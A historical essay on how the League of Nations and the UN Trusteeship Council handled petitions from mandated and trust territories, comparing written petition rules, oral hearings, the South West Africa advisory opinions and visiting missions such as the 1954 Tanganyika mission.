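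But the same agents could organise written petitions, and members might have exposed a false story more easily by questioning a petitioner than by reading a letter. A compromise was also available. Benn quoted the Geneva correspondent of *The Times*, who thought it would be more suitable for one member to meet the petitioner than for the whole Commission to do so. Benn told the House that Lugard had endorsed this view. Such a meeting would have given the petitioner no public platform, and the Commission could still have tested the evidence.

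The powers also pointed to domestic practice. They observed that in countries with rules on the right of petition, petitioners generally could not demand a hearing from the authorities, and they saw no reason for people in a mandated territory to have a greater right.

Benn did not address this comparison directly, but his main argument undermined it. He likened Britain to a rich man who owns a large estate and is guardian of a smaller one. The man may run both the same way, but he has no right to treat the smaller estate as his own. If Britain held Tanganyika in trust for its people, Britain's treatment of petitions at home did not settle how an outside supervisor should treat complaints from Tanganyika. British petitioners also lived under a parliament that voters could replace, while Tanganyikans had no vote in Britain.

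### Were written answers enough?

Britain's reply called hearings "useless" as well as dangerous, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. Britain said it did not understand why the Commission could not tell from the documents whether a petition was well founded, and that the Commission could ask the mandatory power if it needed to know more. Viscount Cecil, a member of the British cabinet, also recommended asking the mandatory power when he spoke in the Lords, and said that hearing petitioners was "as a general practice, a very dangerous one".

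The Commission had already reported that documents sometimes failed to settle the matter. Asking the government more questions might not help, because in the difficult cases the Commission was trying to decide whether to believe the government.

The League's treatment of officials also counts against the British view. In 1924, after the administrator of one territory had come to Geneva, the Commission praised the "eminent advantages" of having such men present. The Council agreed and asked the mandatory powers to send the officials who actually governed the territories. In later years the Commission met High Commissioners from Syria, Iraq and Palestine, the Governor of Tanganyika and even district officers from Togoland. Anker's League of Nations study credits these conversations with clearing up doubtful points and dispelling misunderstandings. It is hard to see why talking to petitioners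 could not have clarified their petitions in the same way that talking to governors clarified their annual reports.

The warnings about intrigue and prestige were a much stronger argument for limiting hearings than for refusing them altogether. The Commission could have heard petitioners in private, only where the documents conflicted, and only after the government had replied.

### Private interviews and special commissions

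The refusal applied to official hearings. Members of the Commission generally thought that each of them could, in a private capacity, meet anyone who wanted to describe conditions in a territory or explain a grievance. The Syrians in Rome had obtained such meetings. A meeting might influence what a member later asked the government's representative, but the petitioner could not attend the session and respond to the answer. Such meetings also favoured people who could reach Europe and knew whom to approach.

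Inspection survived in another form. The Council sent several special commissions to mandated territories, and Anker's League of Nations study lists these decisions:

| Date of decision | Place | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1924 | Frontier between Iraq and Turkey (the Mosul dispute) | Collect the facts that the Council needed to decide the frontier |
| 14 January 1930 | Wailing Wall, Jerusalem | Settle the rights and claims of Jews and Muslims |
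| 9 December 1931 | Frontier between Iraq and Syria | Study the question on the spot |
| 3 October 1932 | Frontier between Iraq and Syria | Mark out the line, with the chairman as arbitrator |
| 16 December 1936 | Sanjak (district) of Alexandretta, Syria | Send three observers to keep the Council informed |
| 29 May 1937 | Sanjak of Alexandretta | Organise and supervise elections |

These were important matters. The Mosul dispute alone concerned about a quarter of Iraq's territory, by Undén's estimate. But none of the commissions on the list investigated how a mandatory power treated the inhabitants in general, which was what the Palestine Arab Congress had wanted. None of them examined a punitive action either, although even Lugard had allowed in 1925 that such an action might justify an inquiry. Most dealt with a dispute between two mandated territories, or between a mandated territory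 and a neighbouring state, that the parties themselves had referred to the Council.

The Council could send people to a mandated territory when it wanted to. In Alexandretta it went much further than a visit or a hearing and took charge of an entire election, which is normally a government's task. Concern about a mandatory power's prestige evidently mattered less when states brought the dispute than when the inhabitants complained.

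In nearly all these cases the Council acted without first consulting the Mandates Commission. In October 1932, however, it asked the Commission whether the proposed frontier between Syria and Iraq suited the interests of the territories affected. The Commission, which had only the investigators' report to go on, replied that it found nothing in the report to justify saying that the line was against those interests. Italy's representative on the Council thought this caution entirely legitimate, since the investigators had seen the evidence at first hand and the Commission had not. He told his colleagues that in similar cases they needed to put the Commission in a position to give a definite opinion.

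## How did the United Nations let petitioners write directly and speak in person?

The Trusteeship Council wrote its rules on petitions in the spring of 1947, during its first session at Lake Success, near New York. Francis Sayre of the United States presided. Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom spoke as trustees, and China, Iraq, Mexico and the United States spoke as states without trust territories. Article 87 of the UN Charter already allowed the Council to accept petitions, but the delegates had to decide how a petition would reach them, whether they could read it before the trustee answered it, and whether its author could speak in person.

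The Trusteeship Council approved the rules on 23 April. Inhabitants no longer had to send their complaints through the government they were complaining about. The Council could also hear petitioners in person, which the League Council had refused to allow its own experts to do in 1927.

### The rules of 1947 beside the League's

The right-hand column of this table gives the main provisions of the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947), with rule numbers in brackets.

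| Matter | League of Nations | Trusteeship Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who could petition | Inhabitants, and outsiders by a separate route | Inhabitants "or other parties" (77) |
| Where to send a petition | Inhabitants: to the mandatory power. Outsiders: to the Commission's Chairman | To the UN Secretary-General, directly or through the administering authority (82) |
| Forwarding | The mandatory power had to forward petitions and could add comments | The authority had to forward petitions promptly, with or without comments (83) |
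| Circulation | The Chairman could set aside outsiders' petitions and merely report them to the members | The Secretary-General sent written petitions promptly to every member (85) |
| Speaking in person | No official hearings | The Council could grant a hearing, usually in support of a written petition (80, 87–91) |
| Courts | No petitions on disputes that a court could decide, or against a regular judgment | Normally the same, but petitions against legislation were admissible (81) |
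| The trustee's side | A representative of the mandatory power answered questions | The authority could send a representative who knew the territory well (92) |
| Outcome | The Commission published its discussions | The Secretary-General told petitioners what the Council had done and sent them the records of its public meetings (93) |

The rules exempted petitions about the one strategic territory, the Pacific islands under American administration, from some of these provisions.

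The 1947 rules kept only one of the League's four grounds for rejecting a petition, the one about courts. They no longer barred petitions that contested the trusteeship itself. Under rule 76, a petition to the Trusteeship Council only had to concern the affairs of a trust territory or the operation of the trusteeship system, so a demand for independence qualified.

By 1955 the Council regarded petitions on general questions, including demands like this, as dealt with when it examined the trustee's annual report, according to the United Nations study of Article 87. It examined only individual grievances separately. Petitioners could now raise the largest political questions with the Council, but they could not expect a ruling addressed to them. The study also counts anonymous petitions separately from those that went through the full procedure, so some of the League's suspicion of unsigned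 complaints remained.

### Who should read a complaint first?

Iraq had been a mandate until 1932, and its delegate, Khalidy, made the bluntest case for direct petitions. He told the Trusteeship Council on 31 March 1947 that people who want to accuse Mr. X do "not submit the accusation to Mr. X". He asked why the Council should exist at all if inhabitants had to take their accusations to the accused.

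None of the trustees insisted that petitions still go through the administering power. Sir Carl Berendsen of New Zealand admitted that he would once have required this, but he was no longer proposing it. The record of the debate, the United Nations' *Fifth Meeting* (1947), shows Sayre and his compatriot Gerig arguing that secrecy was impossible anyway, because petitioners could write to the Secretary-General and give the same text to the newspapers.

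The dispute therefore shifted to timing. France wanted to give the trustee three months to comment and to send the petition and the comments to the Secretary-General together. Makin of Australia warned that a petition circulated alone was a one-sided statement, and that publicity for it could damage the trustee's position and stir up agitation in the territory. Council members, unlike the League's experts, represented governments, and Berendsen worried that these governments, as judges, would have only one side of the case for weeks or months.

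Several delegates argued against a delay. Padilla Nervo of Mexico observed that, even on matters of war and peace, members of the Security Council received one state's complaint against another long before the accused state replied. Gerig thought the trustee would benefit from having the last word, since the most recent view tends to make the strongest impression. Liu Chieh of China said a three-month wait could easily delay a petition by half a year, because the Trusteeship Council met only twice a year. He added that petitioners who expected the trustee to cause delay would bypass it.

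The most telling objection came from Ryckmans of Belgium, itself a trustee, who feared that an authority given three months might use the time to press the petitioner to withdraw. The Baha'is of Baghdad, for example, had dropped a second petition after talking to British officials. Ryckmans still wanted the Secretary-General to hold back each petition until the trustee's comments arrived, so his proposal addressed pressure on the petitioner but not delay.

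Poynton of the United Kingdom then explained the route a petition would take. A group in Dar es Salaam would regard the local administration in Tanganyika as the government, but in law the administering authority was the government in London. There, the Colonial Office would pass the petition to the Foreign Office, which would send it to the delegation in New York. If the time limit began only when the petition reached London, a suspicious person would conclude that local officials could first "fool about with this petition for two or three years".

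The United Nations' *Sixth Meeting* (1947) records that Sayre offered a compromise the next day. The authority would forward a copy of the petition at once, and would have two months before the petition went on the provisional agenda and about another month before the session opened. Until the petition was on the agenda, only Council members need see it, and Sayre trusted them not to make up their minds before hearing both sides.

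The rules the Council adopted were slightly harder on the trustee than this. Under rule 86, a petition normally went on the agenda if the trustee had received it at least two months before the session. For a petition handed to local officials, the two months ran from the day those officials received it, so any delay in Dar es Salaam, for example, left the trustee less time. The trustee was to send its comments at least fourteen days before the session, wherever possible. In urgent cases the Council could shorten the notice after consulting the trustee.

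Under the League, an official could suppress a complaint by failing to forward it. After 1947, an inhabitant who suspected this could write directly to the United Nations in New York. This mainly helped people who could write and knew the address. Liu Chieh pointed out that many inhabitants had too little schooling to draft a petition properly, and he expected visiting missions to be their most useful channel. Rules 84 and 89 allowed mission members to accept written petitions and record spoken ones.

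The trustee still had a clear advantage because it had time to study the petition and prepare a reply before the Council took up the case, while no rule required anyone to show the petitioner that reply beforehand. The petitioner learned the Council's decision afterwards.

### Judgments and laws

Rule 81 kept the League's principle that the supervisor was not a court of appeal. A petition was "normally" inadmissible if it challenged a competent court's judgment or raised a dispute that the courts could decide. The word "normally" gave the Council some discretion. Under the League's stricter rule, Pierre Orts had needed an elaborate argument and a damning British memorandum to get the Baha'is' case considered.

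The exception for legislation was new. The Council could consider a petition that challenged a law as incompatible with the Charter or the trusteeship agreement, even if the trustee's courts had already applied that law. Suppose a farmer lost his land under a local ordinance and a court upheld the loss. The Council normally could not have reviewed the judgment, but the farmer could still have asked it to consider whether the ordinance was compatible with the Charter or the agreement.

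This closed a gap in the League's protection. A trustee made the laws of its territory and its courts enforced them, so sending petitioners back to court was useless if the law itself was unjust and the judge had applied it correctly. They could now challenge the law before the Council, although the Council had no power to repeal it.

### From sorting petitions to drafting answers

Several delegates expected a flood of worthless petitions. Poynton gave an example from Trinidad, where he had been secretary to a commission on the riots of 1937. A man complained to him that the oil companies would not let him go on strike. The man was unemployed and had walked about forty miles to apply for a job so that he could qualify to strike. Poynton asked whether the United Nations wanted hundreds of cases like this, which someone could settle on the spot. Padilla Nervo had already cautioned that complaints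 that seemed minor to the trustee might matter a great deal to the inhabitants.

France proposed a committee of perhaps two or four members to sort the petitions and advise the Council on which ones to reject. The Council adopted a much weaker version. Rule 90 allowed it to appoint an ad hoc committee at the start of each session, with equal numbers from administering and non-administering states. The committee could make a preliminary examination of the petitions, but only the full Council could appraise their substance.

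By 1955 a permanent Standing Committee on Petitions, with nearly the opposite instructions, had replaced this arrangement. The rules required it to report on each petition and recommend what the Council should do. The Council could hardly examine hundreds of personal grievances in detail, so it usually started from the committee's drafts.

The drafts normally referred the petitioner to the trustee's own reply and added recommendations only where the committee saw a need. This was quick, and it was adequate where the trustee had already fixed the problem or the petitioner had misunderstood the facts. It worked badly where the petitioner and the trustee disagreed about what had happened, because referring the petitioner to the trustee's reply did not establish whose account was true.

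The committee treated banned organisations more harshly. At the Council's session of February to April 1956, the committee had before it petitions from political organisations in the French Cameroons that France had since dissolved. Some members believed that the Council could not communicate with bodies that had lost their legal standing, but the committee still had to make a recommendation in each case. Belgium proposed leaving out the usual references to the petitioners and only noting the administering authority's observations, which the committee agreed to by four votes to two each time. According to the United Nations study, the resolutions therefore recorded the trustee's answer without addressing it to the people who had complained.

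The same bans made it harder to meet the duty to tell petitioners the outcome. Many of the Secretariat's letters to the dissolved organisations came back as undeliverable, and the Secretary-General asked the Council what to do. France, the trustee whose bans had caused the problem, suggested writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, and India agreed. The Council took no final decision, but the Secretary-General followed the suggestion.

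As the number of petitions fell, the Council abolished the Standing Committee at its twenty-ninth session, according to a later United Nations study of the Council's practice.

### Asking to speak

Australia and New Zealand had opposed hearings in 1926. In 1947, Australia proposed guaranteeing petitioners the right to speak in support of a written petition. New Zealand accepted that the Council might sometimes want to hear people, provided the trustee knew the accusations in advance and could answer them.

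Poynton wanted hearings only for people who had already submitted a written petition. Otherwise, he argued, anybody could appear without disclosing the subject in advance, and nobody would have prepared the facts. He also predicted that the speakers would mostly be pressure groups that did not represent the inhabitants, because New York was so far from most of the territories. Ryckmans wanted an exception for people with a good reason for being unable to write. Gerig asked for wording that would let the Council decide each case.

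Rule 80 combined these positions. It provided that the Council "may" hear petitioners who wanted to support or elaborate on a written petition, but they had to keep to its subject. In exceptional cases, the Council could hear people who had submitted nothing in writing, if both the Council and the trustee knew the subject beforehand. The rule replaced Australia's guarantee with a permission, so petitioners had no right to a hearing.

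Under the rules, petitioners could send a request to speak straight to the Secretary-General, who had to notify the Council's members promptly. The Council could listen in public or in private, or appoint one or more of its members to hear the petition, much like the compromise Captain Benn had mentioned in 1926. The rules required the United Nations to pay for the travel of visiting missions, but did not require it to pay for petitioners' travel.

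Hearings remained rare. In the four regular sessions of 1955 and 1956, the Council disposed of 956 written petitions under its established procedure, if one adds up the United Nations figures. It granted only six of the fourteen requests to speak. The eight rejections were as follows:

| Requests | Who asked | What the Council did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Petitioners from the French Cameroons | Suggested that they take their grievances to the next visiting mission | Not given |
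| 1 | An organisation in British Togoland that wanted a lawyer living elsewhere to speak for it | Refused; opponents feared a precedent | 7 to 4, with 1 abstention |
| 1 | A petitioner from the French Cameroons who wanted the Council to reconsider an earlier refusal | Refused | 6 to 6 |
| 3 | Political organisations in the French Cameroons | Refused because France had dissolved them and declared them illegal | 7 to 5, with 2 abstentions |

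Seven of the eight came from a single territory, and three of those failed because of a ban imposed by France, the trustee. France may have had public-order reasons for the ban, but the Council did not have to treat it as decisive in choosing who could speak in New York. By doing so, the Council let France exclude its organised critics from a hearing about its own conduct.

The tied vote shows how the Council's equal division could work against a petitioner, since a refusal stood if a second vote did not break the tie.

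All six successful requests came from residents of the territories and concerned general questions the Council was already discussing. The Council heard five of them while it examined the territory's annual report, when the trustee's special representative was there to answer questions. The sixth group, from the French Cameroons, spoke at the session after the Council examined the report, and the Council responded with a resolution making recommendations to France.

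Poynton's prediction about outsiders therefore proved wrong for these sessions, partly because the Council kept out the one non-resident lawyer. Hearings went mainly to representatives of political causes, even though their written petitions received no separate ruling. People with personal grievances could expect the Standing Committee to examine their written petitions separately, but they had little chance of a hearing.

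### A friendlier audience

Article 87 lets both the General Assembly and the Trusteeship Council, which acts under the Assembly's authority, accept petitions. Petitioners who had failed with the Council, or wanted a larger audience, could therefore ask to address the Assembly's Fourth Committee. Some went to both bodies, as the Meru people of Tanganyika did in 1952 over the loss of their land. According to the United Nations study, by the mid-1950s the Assembly still exercised its Article 87 functions directly only by holding hearings.

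The Fourth Committee attracted petitioners largely because trustees were a small minority on it. Every member of the United Nations could sit on the committee, and in the autumn of 1955 only six of the sixty members administered trust territories. Critics of colonial rule could therefore obtain a hearing without winning over a trustee. However, a resolution on the operation of the trusteeship system needed two-thirds of the votes in the full Assembly.

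The Fourth Committee also asked less of petitioners before it agreed to hear them. At the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, Mr. Bell of the United States complained that the Committee often did not know which problems a petitioner wanted to discuss when it considered a request for a hearing. He thought a better procedure would also help petitioners. Mr. Rivas of Venezuela objected to a draft resolution on the subject because he read part of its preamble as a censure of the Committee and of delegations like his own that had always voted in favour of the people of the trust territories. Their exchange appears in the United Nations record of the meeting.

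Bell had a point, because the trustee could not prepare an answer to an accusation it had not seen, and delegates could not check facts they did not know were in dispute. But requiring petitioners to disclose their subject in advance could also create a reason to refuse them, and the Trusteeship Council had already refused many. The Fourth Committee's openness also had limits. It declined a request for a lawyer to speak in circumstances similar to the Togoland case, and Council members cited that decision when they turned down the Togoland organisation.

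### Could South West Africans be heard?

South Africa refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship, so the Council's rules did not apply to the people who lived there. In July 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate was still in force and that the General Assembly had taken over the League's supervision of it. To protect South Africa, the Court added that the Assembly's supervision should not exceed the League's and "should conform as far as possible to the procedure followed" by the League Council. The Assembly later created a Committee on South West Africa to examine reports and petitions, but South Africa refused to cooperate with it.

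The limit caused trouble when people asked to speak to the Committee, because the League had never officially heard a petitioner. In December 1955 the Assembly asked the Court whether oral hearings before the Committee on matters relating to the territory would be consistent with the 1950 opinion. On 1 June 1956 the Court answered yes, by eight votes to five.

The majority did not dispute that the League had refused hearings, but it reasoned that the League Council had the authority to let the Commission hear petitioners. The Council had created the right of petition in 1923 by its own decision and had regulated how the Commission dealt with petitions. The Assembly, as the Council's successor, could therefore authorize hearings too. The League's refusal of 1927 fits this reading, because the rapporteur had left open the possibility of exceptions.

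The judges in the majority also had to show that hearings would not increase South Africa's burden. They reasoned that a hearing gave the Committee a better basis for judging a petition and imposed no new obligation on the mandatory power. The League's written procedure had depended on the government's comments, and South Africa was supplying none. The majority approved hearings on the conditions that the petitioners had already submitted written petitions and that the Assembly was satisfied hearings were necessary for effective supervision.

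Five judges dissented jointly. They argued that the 1950 opinion had bound the Assembly to the procedure the League actually followed, and that the League had consistently declined to hear petitioners. In their view, this procedure did not include a power the League Council might have used but never did.

The 1950 wording favours the dissenters, since a procedure "followed" most naturally means one that was actually used. But the purpose of supervision favours the majority, because the mandatory powers had persuaded the League that hearings were unnecessary on the grounds that the Commission could always question them, and South Africa wanted to keep the ban on hearings while refusing to answer questions. After the opinion, the Assembly could let petitioners from South West Africa speak to the Committee, but it could not make South Africa send anyone to reply.

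## What could a visiting mission see, and what could it change?

The Trusteeship Council sent missions to every trust territory, normally once every three years, to report on political, economic, social and educational conditions. The League had never sent a mission to examine a mandatory power's general treatment of the inhabitants. For an inhabitant who could neither draft a petition nor travel to New York, a visiting mission was probably the only chance to bring a grievance to the Council.

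### Who went, and who sent them

The United Nations rules of 1947 gave the Trusteeship Council most of the control over a visiting mission. The Council chose the members, preferably from among its own delegates, set their terms of reference and could add special instructions. During a visit, the members had to follow those instructions and answered only to the Council. The United Nations paid all the expenses, so a mission did not depend on the trustee for money. The trustee had influence because the Charter required its agreement on dates and the rules let representatives of the local administration assist the mission.

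In practice the Council asked four of its member states, two that administered trust territories and two that did not, to nominate one person each. It then confirmed the nominees, who usually came from the delegations in New York. United Nations staff travelled with them.

Mission members were supposed to act for the Council, not for the governments that had picked them. At its 1967 session, the Council had to approve a mission whose members the governments had not yet named. The Chinese delegate objected that members served as individuals, so the Council should know whom it was approving. According to the United Nations study of the period, the Council approved the mission without the names, left the choice of members to the delegations and let the members elect their own chairman.

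The United Nations studies of Article 87 record the members of each mission and the days it spent in each territory. The table lists ten of the missions sent between 1955 and 1968, with the chairman's country first.

| Year | Members' countries | Days in each territory | Days in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | India, Australia, Syria, United States | British Togoland 16, French Togoland 19 | 55 |
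| 1955 | Haiti, Belgium, China, United States | British Cameroons 17, French Cameroons 32 | 66 |
| 1956 | Britain, Belgium, Guatemala, India | Pacific Islands 28, New Guinea 35, Western Samoa 13, and a stop in Nauru | 105 |
| 1960 | United States, New Zealand, Paraguay, United Arab Republic | Ruanda-Urundi 30, Tanganyika 22 | 62 |
| 1961 | Bolivia, Belgium, India, Britain | Pacific Islands 31 | 46 |
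| 1962 | Britain, Bolivia, India, United States | Nauru 4, New Guinea 36 | 49 |
| 1964 | New Zealand, China, Liberia, Britain | Pacific Islands 31 | 41 |
| 1965 | France, Liberia, Britain, United States | Nauru 5, New Guinea 31 | 51 |
| 1967 | Liberia, France, Australia, Britain | Pacific Islands 35 | 50 |
| 1968 | New Zealand, France, Liberia, United States | New Guinea 43 | 48 |

None of these missions had a member from a state whose territory it was inspecting, except in Nauru, which Britain held in trust jointly with Australia and New Zealand. British diplomats led the missions there in 1956 and 1962, and another took part in 1965.

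The equal split also lost some of its meaning over time. After Togoland and the Cameroons became independent, France counted as a non-administering state and filled one of the two non-administering places in 1965, 1967 and 1968. The League's Commission had a similar weakness.

### A month every three years

Missions visited each territory every three years because the eleven territories lay in three regions (East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific) and the Council sent a mission to one region each year. Neither the Charter nor the rules fixed this interval, and it had nothing to do with how quickly conditions in a territory might change. Someone who lost land a month after a mission left would have to wait almost three years for the next one, or write to the Council in New York.

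The visits also set the schedule for the Council's reports. From the mid-1950s, the Council wrote a comprehensive report on most territories only every third year, when it could draw on a mission's findings, and a shorter one in the years between.

A stay of two to five weeks was short for a large territory. Visitors had limited time to follow up what they heard, and the trustee could cite the short stay as a reason to discount their report.

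In 1960 the Council decided that the Pacific Islands needed a mission of their own, because the islands were so scattered that visitors needed more time than earlier missions had had. The 1961 mission stayed 31 days, compared with 28 for the 1956 mission, which had visited three other territories on the same trip.

### How a mission handled complaints

Under the standard terms of reference, a mission was to consider issues raised in petitions that the Council had already received. It was also to accept new petitions and to investigate on the spot, "in consultation with the local representative" of the trustee, those it thought warranted special investigation. The League's rapporteurs had lacked the power to investigate on the spot in cases such as the dispute over land at Kabbara.

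But the procedure could put petitioners at risk. Under the 1947 rules, the mission had to send the competent local authority a copy of each written petition and of its record of each spoken one. Members who wanted to comment on a petition had to consult the trustee's local representative before submitting their comments to the Council. An inhabitant who gave the mission a complaint about a district officer could therefore expect the administration to learn of it during the visit or soon after. The trustee needed a copy to reply, but sending it to the government in London or Paris would have made a reply possible with less danger to the petitioner.

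Some inhabitants also wanted to change how missions heard their views. In the late 1960s, petitioners in New Guinea asked that the next mission attend meetings of local government councils and hear what people thought about self-government. One suggestion was that the mission include a woman, so that the territory's women leaders could speak freely and apart from men. All four members of the 1968 mission to New Guinea were men. The Council took note of the petitions and referred the petitioners to the trustee's observations and the Council's own discussions.

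After the trip, the mission wrote a report on each territory. According to the United Nations study of the mid-1950s, the trustee and the other Council members received it at once, and the public two to four weeks later. The Council discussed it in the same session as the trustee's annual report, along with the trustee's written observations on the mission's findings. This was better than relying on the annual report alone, because delegates had two descriptions of the same place and could question the trustee's special representative where they differed.

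At the end, the Council usually adopted a resolution that took note of the mission's report and invited the trustee to consider its conclusions carefully. It could also turn some of the findings into its own recommendations. A proposal therefore needed majority support in the mission and then in the Council before the trustee had to respond to it as the Council's view, and the trustee could still refuse it.

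### Tanganyika, 1954

The third mission to Tanganyika arrived on 15 August 1954 and left on 18 September, during a tour that also included Ruanda-Urundi and Somaliland. The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Fourteenth Session Official Records* show that in June the Council had completed the mission's membership by appointing Mason Sears of the United States and John Reid of New Zealand. The Council made Reid chairman by ten votes to none, with two abstentions. The other two members came from India and El Salvador, which held no trust territories.

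Britain gave its own account of the visit for the United Nations' *Examination of the Annual Report on the Administration of Tanganyika, Year 1953* (1955). The mission's members attended many public meetings and held "innumerable interviews", and Britain said they had every opportunity to see both the territory's progress and its problems. They also attended the kind of event that governments like to show visitors, the laying of the foundation stone for a new hospital in Dar es Salaam.

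The same British document sets out the political arrangements planned for the following spring. A new Legislative Council would have 31 members on the government side, including some members of the public whom the Governor trusted to support official policy. The other side would have ten Africans, ten Asians and ten Europeans, who could not defeat the government even if all thirty voted together. Africans made up nearly the whole population but would have the same number of these seats as each of two small minorities.

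The mission concluded that Tanganyika could become self-governing within twenty to twenty-five years and proposed a timetable. Reid, its Chairman, dissented, but Sears, whose own country governed the Pacific Islands, did not join him. The mission had two members from administering states and two from other states, so if Reid and Sears had both opposed the proposal, at most half the mission could have supported it.

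Alan Lennox-Boyd, the British Colonial Secretary, objected both to the mission's main proposals and to its choice of whom to listen to. In March 1955 he told the House of Commons that its report gave "disproportionate emphasis" to the views of the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), though he admitted that he did not know how the mission had divided its time (Hansard, 1955). TANU was an African nationalist party founded in July 1954, a few weeks before the mission arrived. His objection may have been fair, since an organised party can fill a public meeting more easily than people without one. But the mission was supposed to find out what inhabitants wanted, and it could learn more about a new movement by visiting Tanganyika than by reading the annual report.

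Other critics attacked the date itself. In a Commons debate in April, also recorded in Hansard, one member thought it unhelpful to fix a specific date so far ahead, but allowed that a timetable of constitutional changes could be useful once self-government was near. This was a reasonable warning against long-range political forecasts, but a delegate had given a good answer to it in the Trusteeship Council. The General Assembly had invited the trustees, in resolution 558, to estimate how long self-government would take, and Britain had not done so. According to the United Nations record, the delegate argued that the mission had then become responsible for offering a view.

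The delegate was also replying to a complaint that the mission should have consulted local officials about its estimate. The complaint suggests that the visitors had reached their most important conclusion without the administration's guidance.

Reid took part in the Council's debate as New Zealand's delegate. He stressed how vast and complex Tanganyika was, according to another United Nations record. Britain's special representative, Grattan-Bellew, spoke for the administration. TANU also put its case. Its president, Julius Nyerere, addressed the Council in New York in March 1955, so the Council could question the leader of a movement that the mission had taken seriously and Britain had played down. The people who had spoken to the mission at its public meetings had no comparable chance to answer Britain's observations.

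Accounts of the outcome differ in emphasis. Hansard records Lennox-Boyd telling the Commons in May that the Council "did not endorse the major political recommendations" of the mission, in particular the timetable. But according to an editors' note to a letter by Sears in the State Department's published records, the Council's report on Tanganyika recommended intermediate target dates, which Britain opposed. Belgium opposed the same recommendation for Ruanda-Urundi.

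Both accounts can be right, because the Council could decline to adopt a date for self-government and still ask Britain to set dates for particular steps toward it. Sears thought this was a modest request, writing that the United States had joined other countries in asking Britain "merely to consider a course of action". He called timetables a "sacrosanct subject" for the Colonial Office.

Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, a little over seven years after the mission left. The critics were right that nobody could forecast the date reliably, but independence came far sooner than the estimate that had caused indignation in the Tanganyika press. The mission may not have hastened it, since TANU's growth and British policy across Africa could have produced the same result. Only the British files could show how much weight ministers gave to the mission. Its more certain effect was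 to make Britain argue in public, in New York and at Westminster, about when its rule should end.

### The Pacific Islands and Palau

In the strategic territory of the Pacific Islands, the Security Council had final authority over missions, and the United States, the trustee, had a veto there. The Trusteeship Council supervised the territory and reported to the Security Council every year. The United Nations' *Article 83*, a study of practice in the 1970s, records that the Security Council took no action on any of these reports.

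Papua New Guinea's independence in 1975 ended the trusteeship for New Guinea and left the Pacific Islands as the only trust territory. The Trusteeship Council then voted three to one to stop reporting to the General Assembly. The United States, Britain and France argued that the Charter gave the Assembly no role in a strategic territory, and the Soviet Union disagreed. The legal argument was respectable, but the decision meant that the missions' findings no longer went to the Assembly, where critics of colonial rule had most support.

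The membership of the missions narrowed too. For most of the Council's history, the majority had kept the Soviet Union off them. The Soviet Union first nominated a member in 1973, alongside Australia, France and Britain, and its nominee did not share some of the views in the mission's report. At the Soviet delegate's request, the published text attributed these views to only three members. For 1976, the Council opened the mission to any member that wanted to join, except the United States, which was to provide an escort officer. Only France and Britain took part. In July 1976, the Council took note of their mission's report by two votes to none, with two abstentions.

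The missions also began to observe votes on the islands' future. In June 1975 the people of the Northern Mariana Islands voted on whether to become a commonwealth in union with the United States, separately from the rest of the territory. The Soviet Union opposed sending observers because it believed that the United States was breaking up the territory and that a mission would seem to approve. The Council sent one anyway, by four votes to one.

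The Soviet objection had some force, since a mission that only observes a vote accepts the question on the ballot. But many people in the Marianas clearly wanted to separate. Their district legislature had earlier threatened to secede, by force if necessary, "with or without the approval of the United Nations". If the Council had stayed away to protect the territory's unity, the vote would probably have gone ahead without outside observers.

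In July 1978 another mission observed a referendum in the Caroline and Marshall Islands on a constitution for the Federated States of Micronesia. France and Britain nominated all of the mission's six members. Palau and the Marshall Islands voted against the constitution and went on to negotiate their future separately. Palau later became the last remaining trust territory.

Petitioners from the islands got very little from this activity. In the period that *Article 83* covers, the Council examined 53 written petitions and heard 50 petitioners in person. Many wanted compensation for war damage or for land that the United States used for military or commercial purposes. Others raised the resettlement of the people of Bikini and Enewetok, atolls where the United States had tested nuclear weapons. The Council considered the petitions together, took note of them and, where the United States had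 commented, referred the petitioners to those comments. According to the United Nations study, it adopted no resolution on the substance of any petition.

In 1978 the Council told the following year's mission to pay attention to issues raised in petitions. At most four diplomats would therefore take the complaints back to the islands, perhaps to the people who had written them, but the Council did not commit itself to deciding anything when the mission returned.

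An exchange in the mid-1970s shows how little the Council knew about what happened to requests, though it had supervised Micronesia for more than 25 years. A member of the Congress of Micronesia, the territory's elected legislature, asked the Council to make recommendations to the United States about the American High Commissioner's power to veto local laws and the territory's inadequate budget. The High Commissioner answered that the Congress had passed bills over his veto only three times in his five years in office, and that he acted on the advice of Micronesians. When the Soviet delegate asked what the United States did with requests from the Congress, the United States replied that the appropriate department in Washington considered the Council's resolutions. The French delegate then suggested that the Council should in future find out how the United States had followed up such requests.

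### Did the trustee decide what a mission saw?

The trustee knew when a visiting mission was coming, had its own officials accompany the visitors and received copies of the complaints. This gave the administration time to prepare and made it risky for some people to speak. But the trustee's power was greatest before a mission set out.

The Council's rules allowed special investigations between the regular visits, but only if the trustee agreed. In the years covered by the United Nations studies of the mid-1950s and the early 1960s, the Council appointed no special mission under this rule. When the General Assembly asked for one to Togoland, France replied that the Charter provided only for periodic visits and that it could not agree to anything else. France accepted the inquiry as an extra task for the regular mission of 1955, and the Council gave way. The Council also had the regular East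 African mission of 1960 investigate the disturbances in Ruanda-Urundi. This was a sensible way round the need for consent, but it depended on a regular visit being due, so it would have been little use to people who faced a crisis the year after one.

The United States also refused visitors the inhabitants had asked for. The Congress of Micronesia had invited the Assembly's committee on decolonisation to assess conditions, and later to supervise a referendum. This committee was more critical of colonial powers than the Trusteeship Council was. The United States insisted that only the Council should observe the vote in a strategic territory. The islanders' elected representatives could therefore speak to a mission but not choose its members.

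Trustees found it harder to control what a mission learned once it had arrived. In Tanganyika the visitors travelled with official assistance and attended an official ceremony, but still reached conclusions that the Colonial Secretary rejected. They could hear from TANU because it was legal and organised enough to reach them. In the French Cameroons a year later, the mission declined to receive papers sent through political organisations that France had dissolved. The ban therefore kept an entire opposition's papers from the mission, while an escort might have kept the visitors from meeting only a few people.

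Defenders of the system could reply that a meeting on the inhabitants' own ground was still worth a great deal, and the case of the three petitioners from the French Cameroons whom the Council had referred to the next mission partly supports them. That mission toured the two Cameroons between October and December 1955. The petitioners would not have to travel as far as New York, and they would meet people whom the Council had told to listen. But only four people would hear them, the administration would receive a copy of what they said, and the French representative, but not the petitioners, would be present when the Council discussed the mission's report.

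## What happened to petitions when they arrived by the tens of thousands?

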